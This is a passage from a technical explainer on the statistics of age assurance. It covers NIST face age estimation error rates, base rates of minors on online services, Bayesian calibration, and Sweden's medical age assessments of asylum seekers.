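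By a rough calculation, this bias plausibly accounts for nearly half of the false rejections. The calculation assumes that people's ages are spread evenly from 60 to 75, the highest age in the collection, and that the estimates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 4.7 years. About 12% of the estimates would then fall below 60 if they were right on average, compared with about 21% if they were 2.2 years too low. The close match with the measured 21.4% proves little, because the 4.7 years is an assumption chosen to fit the reported MAE at these ages.

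The true error rate may be lower than 21.4%, because the test treats the ages that applicants declared as their real ages. If a man of 57 claims to be 61 and the software estimates 57, the test counts that correct estimate as a mistake. Athar and colleagues cite a government audit that found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions, so such cases exist.

They also tried sending everyone whose estimated age was within six years of 60 to a document check. The estimates stayed the same, and the false rejection rate fell to 3.6% only because people near the limit no longer counted as errors.

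The results look better at 18, with 5.7% of minors estimated to be adults when there is no margin. But these minors include babies and toddlers, who are easy to distinguish from adults. If the test had equal numbers at every age from 0 to 17 and all the errors were at ages 14 to 17, about 26% of those teenagers would be estimated to be adults. Athar and colleagues note that their rates would be higher if they had tested only people near the limit.

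### Results from 2026

NIST's evaluation had grown to as many as 61 algorithms by its update of 6 November 2026. *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, an analysis by the trade news site Biometric Update, lists different leaders for mean absolute error (MAE) and false positive rate (FPR). On the Mexican visa photographs, roc-003 from the American company ROC has the lowest MAE over all ages, at 2.3 years. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, innovatrics-004 from Slovakia has the lowest, at 1.45 years.

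Intellicheck-000 has the lowest FPR on the border photographs, but it is not among the top three for MAE in any of the age groups listed. With a legal age of 18 and a challenge age of 25, it passes 0.2% of under-age males and 0.3% of under-age females. These rates pool several ages, so the rate for 17-year-olds is presumably higher.

A low FPR on one kind of photograph does not guarantee a low FPR on another. Biometric Update looked for algorithms with an FPR below 1% for both sexes on every kind of photograph NIST used. The challenge age was 25 for an age limit of 18, and 28 for a limit of 21. Only idemia-003 qualified, with a highest rate of 0.8%. Therefore, intellicheck-000 must exceed 1% on photographs other than those from the border.

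MAE and FPR can also move in opposite directions when a developer updates its software. Paravision's latest algorithm has an overall MAE of 3.0 years, down from 4.5, but its FPR for females on the border photographs rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. Shufti's overall MAE rose from 4.0 years to 5.7, while its FPR fell by more than half for males, to 2.9%, and rose for females, to 13.8%. These results are compatible because the MAE comes from visa photographs of people of all ages and the FPR from border photographs of young people. But a buyer who relied on MAE would have wrongly expected the FPR to fall for females with Paravision's update and to rise for males with Shufti's.

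Even the ranking by MAE depends on who is in the test. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* reports that roc-003 was clearly first in the previous round when every photograph counted equally, with an MAE of 2.32 years. When every age from 0 to 90 counted equally, its MAE was 3.26 years, behind regula-000 at 3.00. roc-003 does badly on very old people, and the collection has few photographs of them. Neither average measures how often an algorithm would let a 17-year-old buy vodka.

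Developers' tests on their own photographs can give different results from NIST's. According to Biometric Update's account of the November update, the British company Yoti reports that only 0.04% of 14- to 17-year-olds in its test get an estimate of 25 or more. In NIST's August 2025 tables, the version of Yoti's software then current passed 0.8% of males and 5.6% of females in that age range. The software has changed since then, and Yoti tests on selfies, which are also what it mostly trains on. Yoti's figure may well be more relevant to a service whose users take careful selfies, but outsiders cannot check it the way NIST checks a submission.

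### NIST's measure of ineffectiveness

A service may still want one number for how often minors get through. Hanaoka and colleagues call their weighted FPR ineffectiveness and define it as

Ineffectiveness(*T*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ FPRᵢ(*T*) / Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ, summed over all ages *i* below *L*

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of the population aged *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the likelihood that a person of that age would try to get in. The product *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ is proportional to the number of people of that age who are checked. If an operator knows these numbers for its own site, ineffectiveness is the FPR among the minors who try to get in.

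NIST doesn't know how likely people of each age are to make an attempt (*p*ᵢ), so Hanaoka and colleagues assume that attempts become much rarer at younger ages. In their example for a limit of 18, 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and each year of age multiplies the likelihood of an attempt by 2.7. Only the ratios between ages affect the result, so 60% could be replaced by another figure if every other *p*ᵢ changed in proportion. Multiplying every *p*ᵢ by the same number multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by that number.

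The published values look too low for such weights. For regula-000 at a challenge age of 25, the value is 0.3%, although a plain average over ages 14 to 17 is 1.0% and a heavier weight on 17-year-olds can only raise it. The formula for *p*ᵢ explains the difference. It reads

*p*ᵢ = α × exp(*L* − 1 − *i*) / exp(*L* − 1)

which gets smaller as *i* increases, so it gives the most weight to the youngest. To match the example, the formula would have to be α × exp(*i* − (*L* − 1)). With equal numbers of people at each age from 14 to 17, the two versions distribute the weight like this:

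| Age | FPR of regula-000 | Weight in the example | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 3% | 64% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 9% | 24% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 24% | 9% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 64% | 3% |
| **Weighted average** | | **1.9%** | **0.3%** |

NIST apparently calculated its table with the formula as written. The formula's weights also reproduce the published values of 1.7% for cvut-003 and 29.3% for hzailu-001, a Chinese algorithm with very high error rates. The example's weights would give 4.2% and 48%.

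The reversal also affects comparisons between algorithms. The published ineffectiveness of both cvut-001 and unissey-001 is 6.7%, but with the weights in the example it would be 12.9% for cvut-001 and 16.2% for unissey-001. Until NIST corrects the formula or the description, applying one's own weights to the FPRs for each age is safer.

Even with the right formula, the result depends on a guess about how often teenagers of each age try to get access. Attempts to buy alcohol may well become much more common between 13 and 17, but attempts to open a social media account might not.

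### From the FPR to the share of minors among those admitted

To find out what share of the people admitted are minors, an operator has to combine the FPR with the base rate π and the false negative rate (FNR). Out of all visitors, π × FPR are minors who pass and (1 − π) × (1 − FNR) are adults who pass, so

share of minors among those who pass = π × FPR / (π × FPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FNR))

If regula-000 is used at a challenge age of 25 and all the minors are 17, the FPR is 2.4%. NIST gives an FNR of 12.6% if adults of every age from 18 to 71 are equally common. On a site with 100,000 visitors, 10% of them minors, 240 of the 10,000 minors and 78,660 of the 90,000 adults pass, so minors make up 0.3% of those who pass.

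The next table gives the result for other base rates and algorithms. In the second row, the adults are 18, 19 and 20 in equal numbers. Most of them are also estimated to be under 25, and only 7.9% pass.

| Algorithm and adults | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000, adults 18 to 71 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| regula-000, adults 18 to 20 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 17% |
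| cvut-003, adults 18 to 71 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| hzailu-001, adults 18 to 71 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 27% |

Replacing the older adults with people just out of school increases the share of minors among those who pass about tenfold, because fewer adults pass while the software lets through exactly as many minors as before. A service whose users are mostly middle-aged can have a very low share of minors even if its age check stops hardly any of the children who try. With hzailu-001 and a base rate of 2%, 98.9% of those who pass are adults, but more than half of the 17-year-olds also pass.

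The formula covers only people admitted based on the face estimate. Adults who fail it can still get in by showing identification, which slightly lowers the share of minors among those admitted. Minors who borrow an older friend's card raise that share.

Repeated attempts matter more. If a site allowed three photographs and the errors were independent, a 17-year-old would have a 7% chance of passing, compared with 2.4% for one photograph. The real increase is probably smaller, because a person who looks young in the first photograph usually looks young in the next. Even so, NIST's one-photograph rates understate the chance of passing on such a site.

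### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator should ask for the share of people at each year of age who pass at the challenge age the service will use, instead of an MAE. For a limit of 18, this means separate figures for 13-, 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds and for young adults. NIST's report cards for individual algorithms define this quantity as FPR(*x*, *y*), the share of *x*-year-olds whose estimated age is at least *y*. A regulator needs these figures to account for the age mix of a particular service, and can't recover them from an average.

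The figures need sample sizes. If a developer tests 100 17-year-olds and none of them pass, the true pass rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of no passes in 100 people. In general, if none of *n* people pass, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 people of that age with no passes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

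NIST's tables contain entries such as "0.000 ± 0.000" for 17-year-old men from one region. The margin of error is zero only because nobody in the sample passed, so it does not indicate how high the true rate might be.

The sample size should be the number of people, not photographs. The border collection has more than four photographs per person on average, and several photographs of one girl who looks 25 are not independent evidence. The regulator should also ask what kind of photographs they were, and whether the developer chose the challenge age before or after the test. Athar and colleagues warn that a margin chosen on the test data gives a result that can't fairly be compared with other systems' results.

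A developer could easily provide the same figures for several challenge ages. For people of a given age, the difference between the figures for two challenge ages is the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. For example, regula-000 gives 2.4% of 17-year-olds an estimate of 25 or more and 0.5% an estimate of 28 or more, so it gives 1.9% of them an estimate between 25 and 28. It gives 8.9% of 20-year-olds an estimate in that range, so such an estimate is almost five times as likely for a person of 20 as for a person of 17.

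## Estimating the share of minors among a service's users

Bayes' rule requires a base rate, here the share of minors among the people checked, and few services know it. Minors have a reason to lie about their age wherever a service restricts them, so registration records undercount them. The share can also differ within the same site depending on whether the service checks every visitor, only new accounts, or only people who try to open adult material.

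The same is true of asylum authorities. Mostad and Tamsen point out that an authority may order a medical age assessment for every applicant, only for those it might reclassify, or only for those it firmly believes to be adults.

The share of people who pass an age check varied widely between the British services studied by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services, which Ofcom does not claim are representative. Between July and November 2025, an average of 65% of the people who completed a check on a pornography service passed as 18 or over. The average was 70% on dating services and 83% on social media services that check age only for certain content. Individual pornography services ranged from 44% to 96%. The people who did not pass are not all minors, because some services count a person as passing only if the estimate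 reaches a challenge age. Ofcom warns that the percentages probably reflect who is checked, and at what point, as well as how good the check is.

An operator can estimate the share of minors among its users from the ages users declare, from population counts and surveys, from a random sample of users who show documents, or from the age estimator's results.

### Ages that users declare

The simplest method is to count the accounts whose registered date of birth belongs to a minor. This count is almost certainly too low. According to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*, an Ofcom survey in August 2024 found that 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds and 20% of 8- to 15-year-olds with a social media profile had a profile age of at least 18.

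An operator could use such a figure to correct its estimate of the share of minors. Suppose declared minors hold 10% of a service's accounts, 22% of minors claim to be adults, and no adults claim to be minors. The declared minors are then 78% of all minors, so minors hold 10/0.78, or 12.8%, of the accounts. About 3% of the accounts registered to adults belong to minors. The correction is impossible on a site that only admits people who claim to be 18, because it has no declared minors to scale up. The correction may also be too large for any single platform, since the 22% includes children who have an adult profile on just one of the platforms in the survey.

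Ofcom commissioned the survey because it lacked robust information from the platforms, according to its *Children's user ages 2024 wave 3 chart pack* (2024). The next wave, reported in Ofcom's *Children's Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study* (2025), asked the same core questions. The polling company YouGov contacted parents on its panel in January and February 2025, and children answered through their parents' accounts. The final sample had 1,793 children aged 8 to 17, and Ofcom could calculate a profile age for 1,544 of them.

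One survey question was "What date of birth was used when your profile was set up?" The possible answers included a parent's birthday and the child's own birthday with an earlier year. Another question, about the date now on the profile, included a reminder that nobody would get into trouble for answering truthfully. Some children will have hidden a false date anyway, especially with a parent nearby, and Ofcom treats the results as minimum proportions.

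Many of the profile ages also rest on an assumption, because 415 of the 1,544 children (27%) did not know what age they had given when they joined. If such a child had joined below the minimum age, Ofcom assumed that they had entered 13. A 14-year-old who joined at 11 therefore gets a profile age of 16. If the child actually entered 18, the survey misses an adult profile.

Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* says that Ofcom has cancelled the next wave because the method is "no longer feasible" now that its codes for protecting children are in force. The existing results describe children's profiles before services introduced most of their current checks.

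### Population counts and usage surveys

Another method multiplies the number of children in the population by the share who use the service. Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17 year olds recalled use of services in United Kingdom* (2026) reproduces results from an Ofcom survey of 6,529 children, in which 60% said they used TikTok and 50% Snapchat. The UK has very roughly 8 million people aged 8 to 17, so 60% is about 4.8 million. If a service with that many child users also had 25 million adult users (an invented figure), its base rate would be 16%.

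This calculation does not rely on the birth dates on profiles, which can be false, but it counts a child who looks at the service once a month the same as one who uses it daily. It also includes children who watch on a parent's account and never face an age check. Asking children directly about pornography probably gives figures that are much too low.

Tracking software on children's devices does not rely on memory or honesty. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2025) describes a study of this kind, which had to exclude devices that adults seemed to use heavily. The latest round covers children aged 8 to 14, so it leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, the minors most likely to pass a check for 18. Ipsos iris, a commercial panel that Ofcom also uses, starts at age 15, so covering all minors would mean combining two panels with different methods.

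Surveys can also help estimate the age distribution among minors, which affects the posterior too. Among the children with a TikTok profile in the Ofcom survey of early 2025, 36% were aged 8 to 12, 35% were 13 to 15 and 29% were 16 or 17. The share aged 8 to 12 is probably too high, because YouGov screened out children without any profile and then weighted the rest to match the ages of all children in the country, although younger children are less likely to have a profile.

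### Checking a random sample against documents

An operator can also choose visitors at random and ask each for a document, whatever their estimated age. If everyone supplied a genuine document, the sample would give an unbiased estimate of the base rate. With 50 minors among 1,000 people, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Refusals are a much bigger problem than sample size. Suppose 20% of the sample leave without showing anything and 4% of the rest are minors. The base rate would be 3.2% if everyone who left was an adult and 23.2% if everyone who left was a minor. The true rate is probably above 4%, because minors are less likely to have a suitable document and have more reason to leave, but the sample cannot show how far above.

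The type of check matters too. In the Ofcom data, 96% of people who used open banking (a confirmation of age from their bank) passed as 18 or over, compared with 73% for photo identification and only 40% for credit cards. It seems unlikely that most people who tried a credit card were children, and many may have been adults whose card the system did not accept. The operator should therefore count someone as a minor only if a document shows a date of birth below the limit, and count failed checks as unknown. Minors who borrow a document will still make the estimate too low.

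### Working back from the share flagged

An operator with an age estimator already knows what share of visitors get an estimate below some threshold. Call these visitors flagged, and their share *q*. If the estimator flags a share *s* of minors and a share *f* of adults, then

*q* = π × *s* + (1 − π) × *f*

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the threshold is the challenge age, *s* is 1 minus the false positive rate and *f* is the false negative rate.

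Suppose the software flags 12% of visitors, and tests have shown that it flags 95% of minors and 8% of adults. The share of minors among visitors is then (12 − 8)/(95 − 8) = 4/87, or 4.6%. If the software flags 10% of adults instead, the share is 2/85, or 2.4%. If it flags 12% of adults, the share is zero, and above that the formula gives a negative share, which means at least one input is wrong.

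The result is much less sensitive to *s*. If the software flags only 85% of minors instead of 95%, the estimated base rate rises from 4.6% to 5.2%. An error in the number of flagged adults matters more because, at a base rate of 4.6%, adults make up about 7.6 of the 12 visitors flagged in every hundred. Even a modest error in that number is large compared with the number of minors.

Data from more visitors makes *q* more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty in *f*, which comes from tests on people of known age. If the developer tested 1,000 adults and flagged 8% of them, the margin of error on *f* is about 1.7 points, which alone allows a base rate from 2.7% to 6.4%.

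The value of *f* also depends on how old the site's adults are. Suppose the estimator from the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, is used to flag every estimate below 18. It flags 85% of minors if they are spread evenly from 13 to 17. It flags 4.2% of adults aged 18 to 47 but 18% of those aged 18 to 24. On a university site where 10% of users are minors and the rest are 18 to 24, it would flag 24.7% of all users. An operator who assumed the 4.2% rate for adults would conclude that about a quarter of the users were minors.

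The share of minors calculated from the British data depends heavily on the ages of the adults. According to Ofcom, on average 58% of the people who had their face scanned passed as adults, so 42% did not. Suppose all the services used a challenge age of 25 and software with the error rates that NIST measured for regula-000, which flags about 99% of 14- to 17-year-olds. If adults of every age from 18 to 71 were equally common, the software would flag 12.6% of them, and minors would make up 34% of the people scanned. If the adults were young enough for the software to flag 40% of them, minors would make up 3%. The real services use various programs and thresholds, so neither figure is an estimate for British websites.

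A lower threshold makes the estimated share of minors depend less on the adults' ages. If the estimator in the example flags only people it estimates to be under 15, *f* falls from 4.2% to 0.7% for adults aged 18 to 47. But the estimator then flags only half of the minors, and only 21% of 17-year-olds, so the result depends more on the ages the operator assumes for the minors.

### Estimating the whole age distribution

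An operator can use every age estimate, rather than just counting flags, and find the mix of true ages that best reproduces the estimates. The likelihood of each estimate at each true age is known from tests, so only the share of visitors at each age is unknown.

In practice, 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds get almost the same spread of estimates. Very different mixes of the two fit the data about equally well, and a program that is free to choose any age distribution may pick an absurd one. Mostad and colleagues restrict the choice to mixtures of a small menu of plausible age priors. If γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the weights of the priors, which add up to one, then

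P(result *k*) = the sum of γⱼ × Pⱼ(*k*) over all priors *j* on the menu

Here Pⱼ(*k*) is the probability of result *k* in a group whose ages follow prior *j*. The analyst can calculate these probabilities in advance and, as results accumulate, estimate the weights that explain how often each result occurs.

Mostad and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated young men, with ages scattered around a mean of 17.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About 63% of such a group are minors, but the simulated authority started with a prior that put the share at 10%. For a man with a fully mature knee and wisdom tooth, this prior gave an 81% probability of being an adult. The true age distribution gave 46%, and the mixture that the program learned from the 1,000 results gave 42%. (The doubts raised earlier about the odds in this paper apply here too, but all three probabilities come from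 the same calculation.)

So the program corrected a very bad starting point without using anyone's actual age. The task was easier than a real one, though, because the researchers used the same maturity curves to simulate the results and to interpret them. With a real group, the curves may also be wrong.

### The Swedish age assessments of 2017

Sweden provides a real case. In 2017 the country's forensic medicine board, Rättsmedicinalverket (RMV), examined 9,280 males whose claim to be under 18 the authorities doubted. RMV classified a male as an adult if either his knee, on an MRI scan, or his wisdom tooth, on an X-ray, was fully mature. It had not published a study testing the combined procedure on people of known age. (Mostad and Tamsen give the number of males as 9,617 in some places, but this is evidently the total including 337 females.)

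Critics soon asked how many children RMV was misclassifying. Barnens Asylrättscentrum's *Sammanställning av kritiken mot medicinska åldersbedömningar år 2017 och framåt* (2019), a chronology of the dispute by a Swedish legal advice centre for child asylum seekers, records an objection by the statisticians Johan Bring and Lars Rönnegård. They argued in February 2018 that nobody could calculate this risk, because nobody knew the ages of the people tested. Mostad and Tamsen tried to estimate the ages and the error rates together, from these counts:

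| Result | Males |
|---|---|
| Knee and tooth mature | 4,176 |
| Only knee mature | 1,735 |
| Only tooth mature | 348 |
| Neither mature | 1,087 |
| No usable result for knee, tooth or both | 1,934 |

For their prior, they started with an age curve that runs from 15 to 30 and puts 35% of the males below 18. They call this curve "rather arbitrarily chosen", so they allowed the data to change it a lot. They divided it into 100 equally probable ages and let the share at each age vary randomly around 1%. Under their formula, the share of children could be anything from about 2% to 85% before they looked at the results.

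The maturity curves also needed priors, because published estimates vary. In the studies Mostad and Tamsen examined, the age by which half of males have a mature wisdom tooth ranged from 18.6 to 20.9. They took 19.5 for the tooth and 18.5 for the knee, each with a margin of 1.6 years. A computer then tried a million combinations of age mixes and maturity curves, favouring those that reproduced the counts in the table.

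An estimated 15% of the males were children, with a 95% interval from 1% to 34%. RMV's rule classified about 33% of the children as adults (6% to 61%) and about 7% of the adults as children. Because adults far outnumbered children, they still made up about 41% of the males classified as children.

The calculation that gives the 33% also gives an expected 1,380 children, 550 of them classified as adults, which is 40%. The percentages differ because the 33% is an average that counts every simulated combination equally, and the error rate tends to be higher in combinations with more children. The figure to use for the expected number of children misclassified is 550.

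A single error rate for children hides large differences by age, as it does with face estimates. VoF's *Åldersbestämningar en statistisk utmaning* (2018), from a Swedish association for popular science education, calls it meaningless to speak of one risk for children as a group. The average maturity curves that Mostad and Tamsen obtained support this. Under them, RMV's rule would classify as adults about 5% of boys aged fifteen and a half, 17% at sixteen and a half and 42% at seventeen and a half.

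Mostad and Tamsen then moved their priors for the two maturity curves up or down by a year. In the main analysis, 19% of the males with only a mature knee were children, and changing the priors gave figures from 7% to 41%. For males with only a mature tooth, the main figure was 24% and the range was 11% to 46%. They are confident that both figures lie between 10% and 40%, which is a slightly narrower range than their own results gave. They also believe that the starting curve for ages has little influence, because they allowed it to vary so much.

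Such data cannot set the age scale, however flexible the prior. If every male were a year younger and every knee and tooth matured a year earlier, the counts would be exactly the same, so the scale has to come from outside knowledge about maturity. The counts do give good evidence that knees mature before teeth, by 1 to 1.5 years in RMV's readings, because five times as many males had only a mature knee as had only a mature tooth. Age estimates from faces have the same limit. If the lighting on a site makes everyone look a year older, the operator cannot tell this from the estimates alone, because an older group of users would produce the same estimates.

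German researchers who had developed a similar knee method re-examined 137 knees that RMV had classified as mature, and judged 75 of them immature. The 137 knees are not a random sample, because people had requested these second opinions privately, but the disagreement suggests that curves from published studies may not fit RMV's readings.

In an October 2018 statement quoted by Barnens Asylrättscentrum, RMV replied to its critics that earlier knee maturity had not affected how it used the results, because a closed growth plate was still unusual in people under 18. Whether it is unusual depends on the minors' ages. Using the average curve from the 2018 analysis, about 8% of boys have a mature knee at 16, but 34% do at 17.5.

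In June 2020 the government ordered an independent review, published as SOU (2021) in its series of official reports. For this review, Sweden's agency for health technology assessment (SBU) examined the research on both methods and found it insufficient, according to SBU's *Remissvar för delbetänkande Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (2022). By August 2022 RMV had adopted a probability model for asylum cases, described in Rättsmedicinalverket (2022).

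RMV's model for criminal cases uses a uniform prior instead of an estimate of the age mix of the people tested. Rättsmedicinalverket (2024) explains that a suspect or complainant does not belong to a fixed population, so no age distribution is available. For the knee, RMV chose a prior with equal numbers of years on each side of 18, which implies that 50% of those tested are minors, compared with an estimate of 15% for the asylum seekers of 2017. Criminal suspects may well have a different age mix from asylum seekers, but there is no particular reason to expect half of them to be minors.

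### How a check changes the users

A base rate measured before a service introduces an age check may be wrong soon afterwards. The 32 services in the Ofcom report completed 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the first half. Many pornography sites with checks lost much of their traffic, while some sites without them became more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks.

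An age check's effect on the base rate depends on who leaves. Suppose a site starts with 10 minors and 90 adults. If half of the minors and a tenth of the adults leave, the share of minors falls to 5 out of 86, or 5.8%. If half of the minors and 40% of the adults leave, perhaps because the adults don't want to show their faces to a pornography site, the share falls only to 5 out of 59, or 8.5%. Meanwhile, the share of minors may rise on a site without checks.

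Checks also change the group of people who still have to be checked. The monthly number of checks in the British data peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because, as Ofcom suggests, many services remember a user's result. The first checks cover a service's existing users, while later ones mostly cover newcomers, who may be younger. Repeated attempts can also raise the share of checks that involve minors. If 10 minors try three times each and 90 adults try once each, minors make up 10% of the people but 25% of the checks.

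The share of visitors flagged cannot by itself show whether minors have left or have learned to fool the software. Suppose minors still make up 10% of visitors, but the software now flags only 60% of them instead of 95%, and still flags 8% of adults. The share of visitors flagged falls to 13.2%. An operator who uses the old value of 95% would calculate that minors make up 6% of visitors and wrongly conclude that minors had left. Checking the ages of a fresh sample of visitors against documents would help to distinguish the two explanations.

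An operator therefore has to repeat the estimate after every substantial change to the check or the law. A limit of 16, which Australia has applied to social media since December 2025, also requires a different count from a limit of 18. According to Ofcom, the UK government expects similar restrictions to take effect in spring 2027, so British services will need to estimate how many of their users are under 16.

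### Reporting a range of base rates

Every method leaves considerable uncertainty, so an operator should report low, central and high base rates and calculate the posterior probability for each. The example with 12% of visitors flagged gave a base rate of 4.6%, with a range of 2.7% to 6.4%. The table combines these base rates with the likelihood ratios from the earlier worked example.

| Estimate | Base rate 2.7% | Base rate 4.6% | Base rate 6.4% |
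|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 40% | 49% |
| 18 | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

The choice of base rate hardly matters for a visitor whose estimated age is 25, but for an estimate of 18, the probability of being a minor more than doubles from the low base rate to the high one.

This range covers only the uncertainty from testing the software on 1,000 adults. The full range would be wider, because the site's adults may be younger than those in the test and its cameras may be worse. The operator can show the effect of such differences by repeating the calculation with other plausible inputs, as Mostad and Tamsen did with their maturity curves, and reporting the lowest and highest results. The operator should also state whether the base rate refers to people, accounts or checks, when the data were collected, and what ages it assumed within each group.

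Results from a second method can narrow the range. In the earlier example of a document sample, the base rate had to be between 3.2% and 23.2% whatever the ages of the people who left, apart from sampling error and borrowed documents. If both examples came from the same site, the document sample would make the lowest values from the flags, 2.7% to 3.2%, unlikely. If the two ranges did not overlap, the operator should look for the wrong assumption before using either range, because averaging them would not be justified.

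## Calibrating an age estimator whose training data had a different age mix

Even after an operator has worked out the share of minors on a site, every estimate from the age estimator still reflects the mix of ages in the photographs its developer trained it on. If that mix differs from the site's, a probability taken straight from the software can be calibrated for people like those in the photographs but badly wrong for the site's users.

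### How the training ages affect the estimate

Suppose a certain look is equally common among 16-year-olds and 20-year-olds and never occurs at other ages. If the training collection has as many 16-year-olds as 20-year-olds, the people in it with that look are 18 on average. If it has three 20-year-olds for every 16-year-old, they are 19 on average. Since a network returns roughly the average from its training collection, networks trained on these two collections give different estimates for the same photograph.

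Bayes' rule shows where the training ages enter. For an image *x*, the network approximates

E[*a* given *x*] = Σ *a* × P(*x* given *a*) × P_train(*a*) / Σ P(*x* given *a*) × P_train(*a*)

where both sums run over all ages and P_train(*a*), the share of the training collection aged *a*, acts as an age prior.

The effect is easiest to calculate with bell curves. Let the training ages have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. Let *y* be the age that the face suggests on its own, which equals the person's age plus an error with standard deviation σ. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then

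*â* = *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = *s*²/(*s*² + σ²)

Since *k* is less than one, the estimate lies between *y* and the average training age. It is closer to the average when faces are hard to read (a large σ) or the training ages are close together (a small *s*).

The table compares three networks with σ = 2.5 years, as in the earlier worked example. In the second and third rows, *s* is 5 years, so *k* is 0.8.

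| Training ages | Average estimate at 17 | Average estimate at 20 | Average estimate at 40 | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a wide range | 17 | 20 | 40 | 0.07% |
| Mostly adults, mean 30 | 19.6 | 22 | 38 | 0.35% |
| Mostly children, mean 12 | 16 | 18.4 | 34.4 | under 0.001% |

The network trained mostly on adults lets through five times as many 17-year-olds as the first network, though both extract the same information from a face. The adult-trained network is working correctly, since among people like those in its training data, those with an estimate of 22 are 22 on average. But 20-year-olds also get an estimate of 22 on average, because the training data has far more people slightly over 22 than slightly under.

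### Directional errors in NIST's tests

*Beyond accuracy*, Biometric Update's 2026 analysis of NIST's results, examines the mean error, which, unlike the mean absolute error (MAE), shows whether estimates are too high or too low on average. It finds that software broadly tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Two of the most accurate algorithms, roc-002 and yoti-004, markedly overestimate teenagers' ages. Biometric Update points out that such software stops fewer of the teenagers just below an age limit.

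A training prior would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes. For example, an estimator that never returns a negative age can only err upwards for a newborn. Developers rarely publish the ages in their training collections, so outsiders can't check how much of the error comes from the age mix.

In the November update, the MAE of Shufti's algorithm fell from 10.3 years to 5.9 for people aged 65 and over but rose from 2.9 years to 11.9 for children, according to Biometric Update. A shift towards older people in the training data would have this effect, but other changes might too, and the article doesn't give a cause.

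An average error over a wide age range can hide an estimator's pull toward the middle of that range. On photographs of people aged 14 to 52, Biometric Update reports that innovatrics-004 estimates people about 0.3 years too young, paravision-001 about 0.8 years too old and shufti-001 about 1.2 years too old. An algorithm that estimated teenagers two years too old and people in their forties two years too young could have an average error near zero. A buyer concerned with a limit of 18 therefore needs separate mean errors for ages 16, 17, 18 and 19.

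### Age mimicry in bones and teeth

Researchers who estimate age from skeletons met this problem long before facial age estimation existed, and they call it age mimicry. The estimated ages of a group of skeletons tend to reproduce the age structure of the reference collection used to develop the method. If a bone didn't change with age, for example, a regression would give every skeleton the average age of the collection. *Applicability, reliability, and accuracy of age‐at‐death estimation methods*, a study of a modern Italian population, traces the concept to Bocquet-Appel and Masset, who worked in palaeodemography, the study of past populations through their remains.

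The same bias occurs when age is estimated from the teeth of living people. *Dental age estimation*, a review of manual and automated methods, also calls it "attraction to the middle". It reports that traditional regression methods overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people when researchers apply them to new groups, and warns that a minor could therefore be assessed as an adult.

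The usual remedy in skeletal work is transition analysis. Like the Swedish model for teeth and bones, it combines the likelihood of each stage at each age with an age prior, instead of predicting age directly from the stage. *Mixed cumulative probit* states that this Bayesian approach reduces the effects of age mimicry, and that a prior containing information about the population gives more accurate ages than a uniform one.

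### Why subtracting the average error is not enough

A developer might try to remove the pull by adjusting the estimates. Researchers who estimate age from brain scans routinely do this because their models have the same tendency, which *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) calls regression to the mean. They usually fit a straight line relating predicted age to chronological age, then use it to correct new predictions.

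Some versions can't be used for an age check because they require the person's chronological age, which is unknown in an age check. The correction in *ReBA-Pred-Net* (2026) is one example. It makes sense in medicine, where doctors know the patient's age and want to know whether the brain looks older.

*ERMoE* (2025) uses a version that needs only the prediction. It fits the line *ŷ* = *c* + *by* to the training data, where *y* is chronological age and *ŷ* the prediction, and corrects each new prediction to (*ŷ* − *c*)/*b*. On scans of 797 people outside the training data, the raw prediction rose by 0.887 years for each extra year of age and the corrected prediction by 0.949 years, so some of the pull remained. These figures imply that *b* was about 0.93, closer to one than the raw slope of 0.887 for new people. A model generally fits the people it was trained on better than new people, so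 a correction learned from the training data tends to be too small.

Removing the pull toward the middle can also make individual estimates less accurate, because spreading the estimates back out enlarges their random errors too. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) reports that a linear correction removed the bias but raised the mean absolute error from 7.3 years to 8.8 and the standard deviation of the errors from about 9 years to 11.

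For the network in the table that was trained mostly on adults, the correction would be (*â* − 6)/0.8, which turns an estimate of 22 into 20. Applying it with a challenge age of 25 passes the same visitors as raising the challenge age to 26 and leaving the estimates uncorrected. The correction still doesn't give the operator a probability that the visitor is a minor.

### Treating the estimate as a measurement

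One way to get that probability is to treat the estimate like a reading from an instrument with known quirks. The operator, or a tester on its behalf, takes three steps:

1. Photograph people of known age under the conditions of the service, with enough people at each age around the limit.
2. Record how the estimates are distributed at each age.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with the age prior of the service's users.

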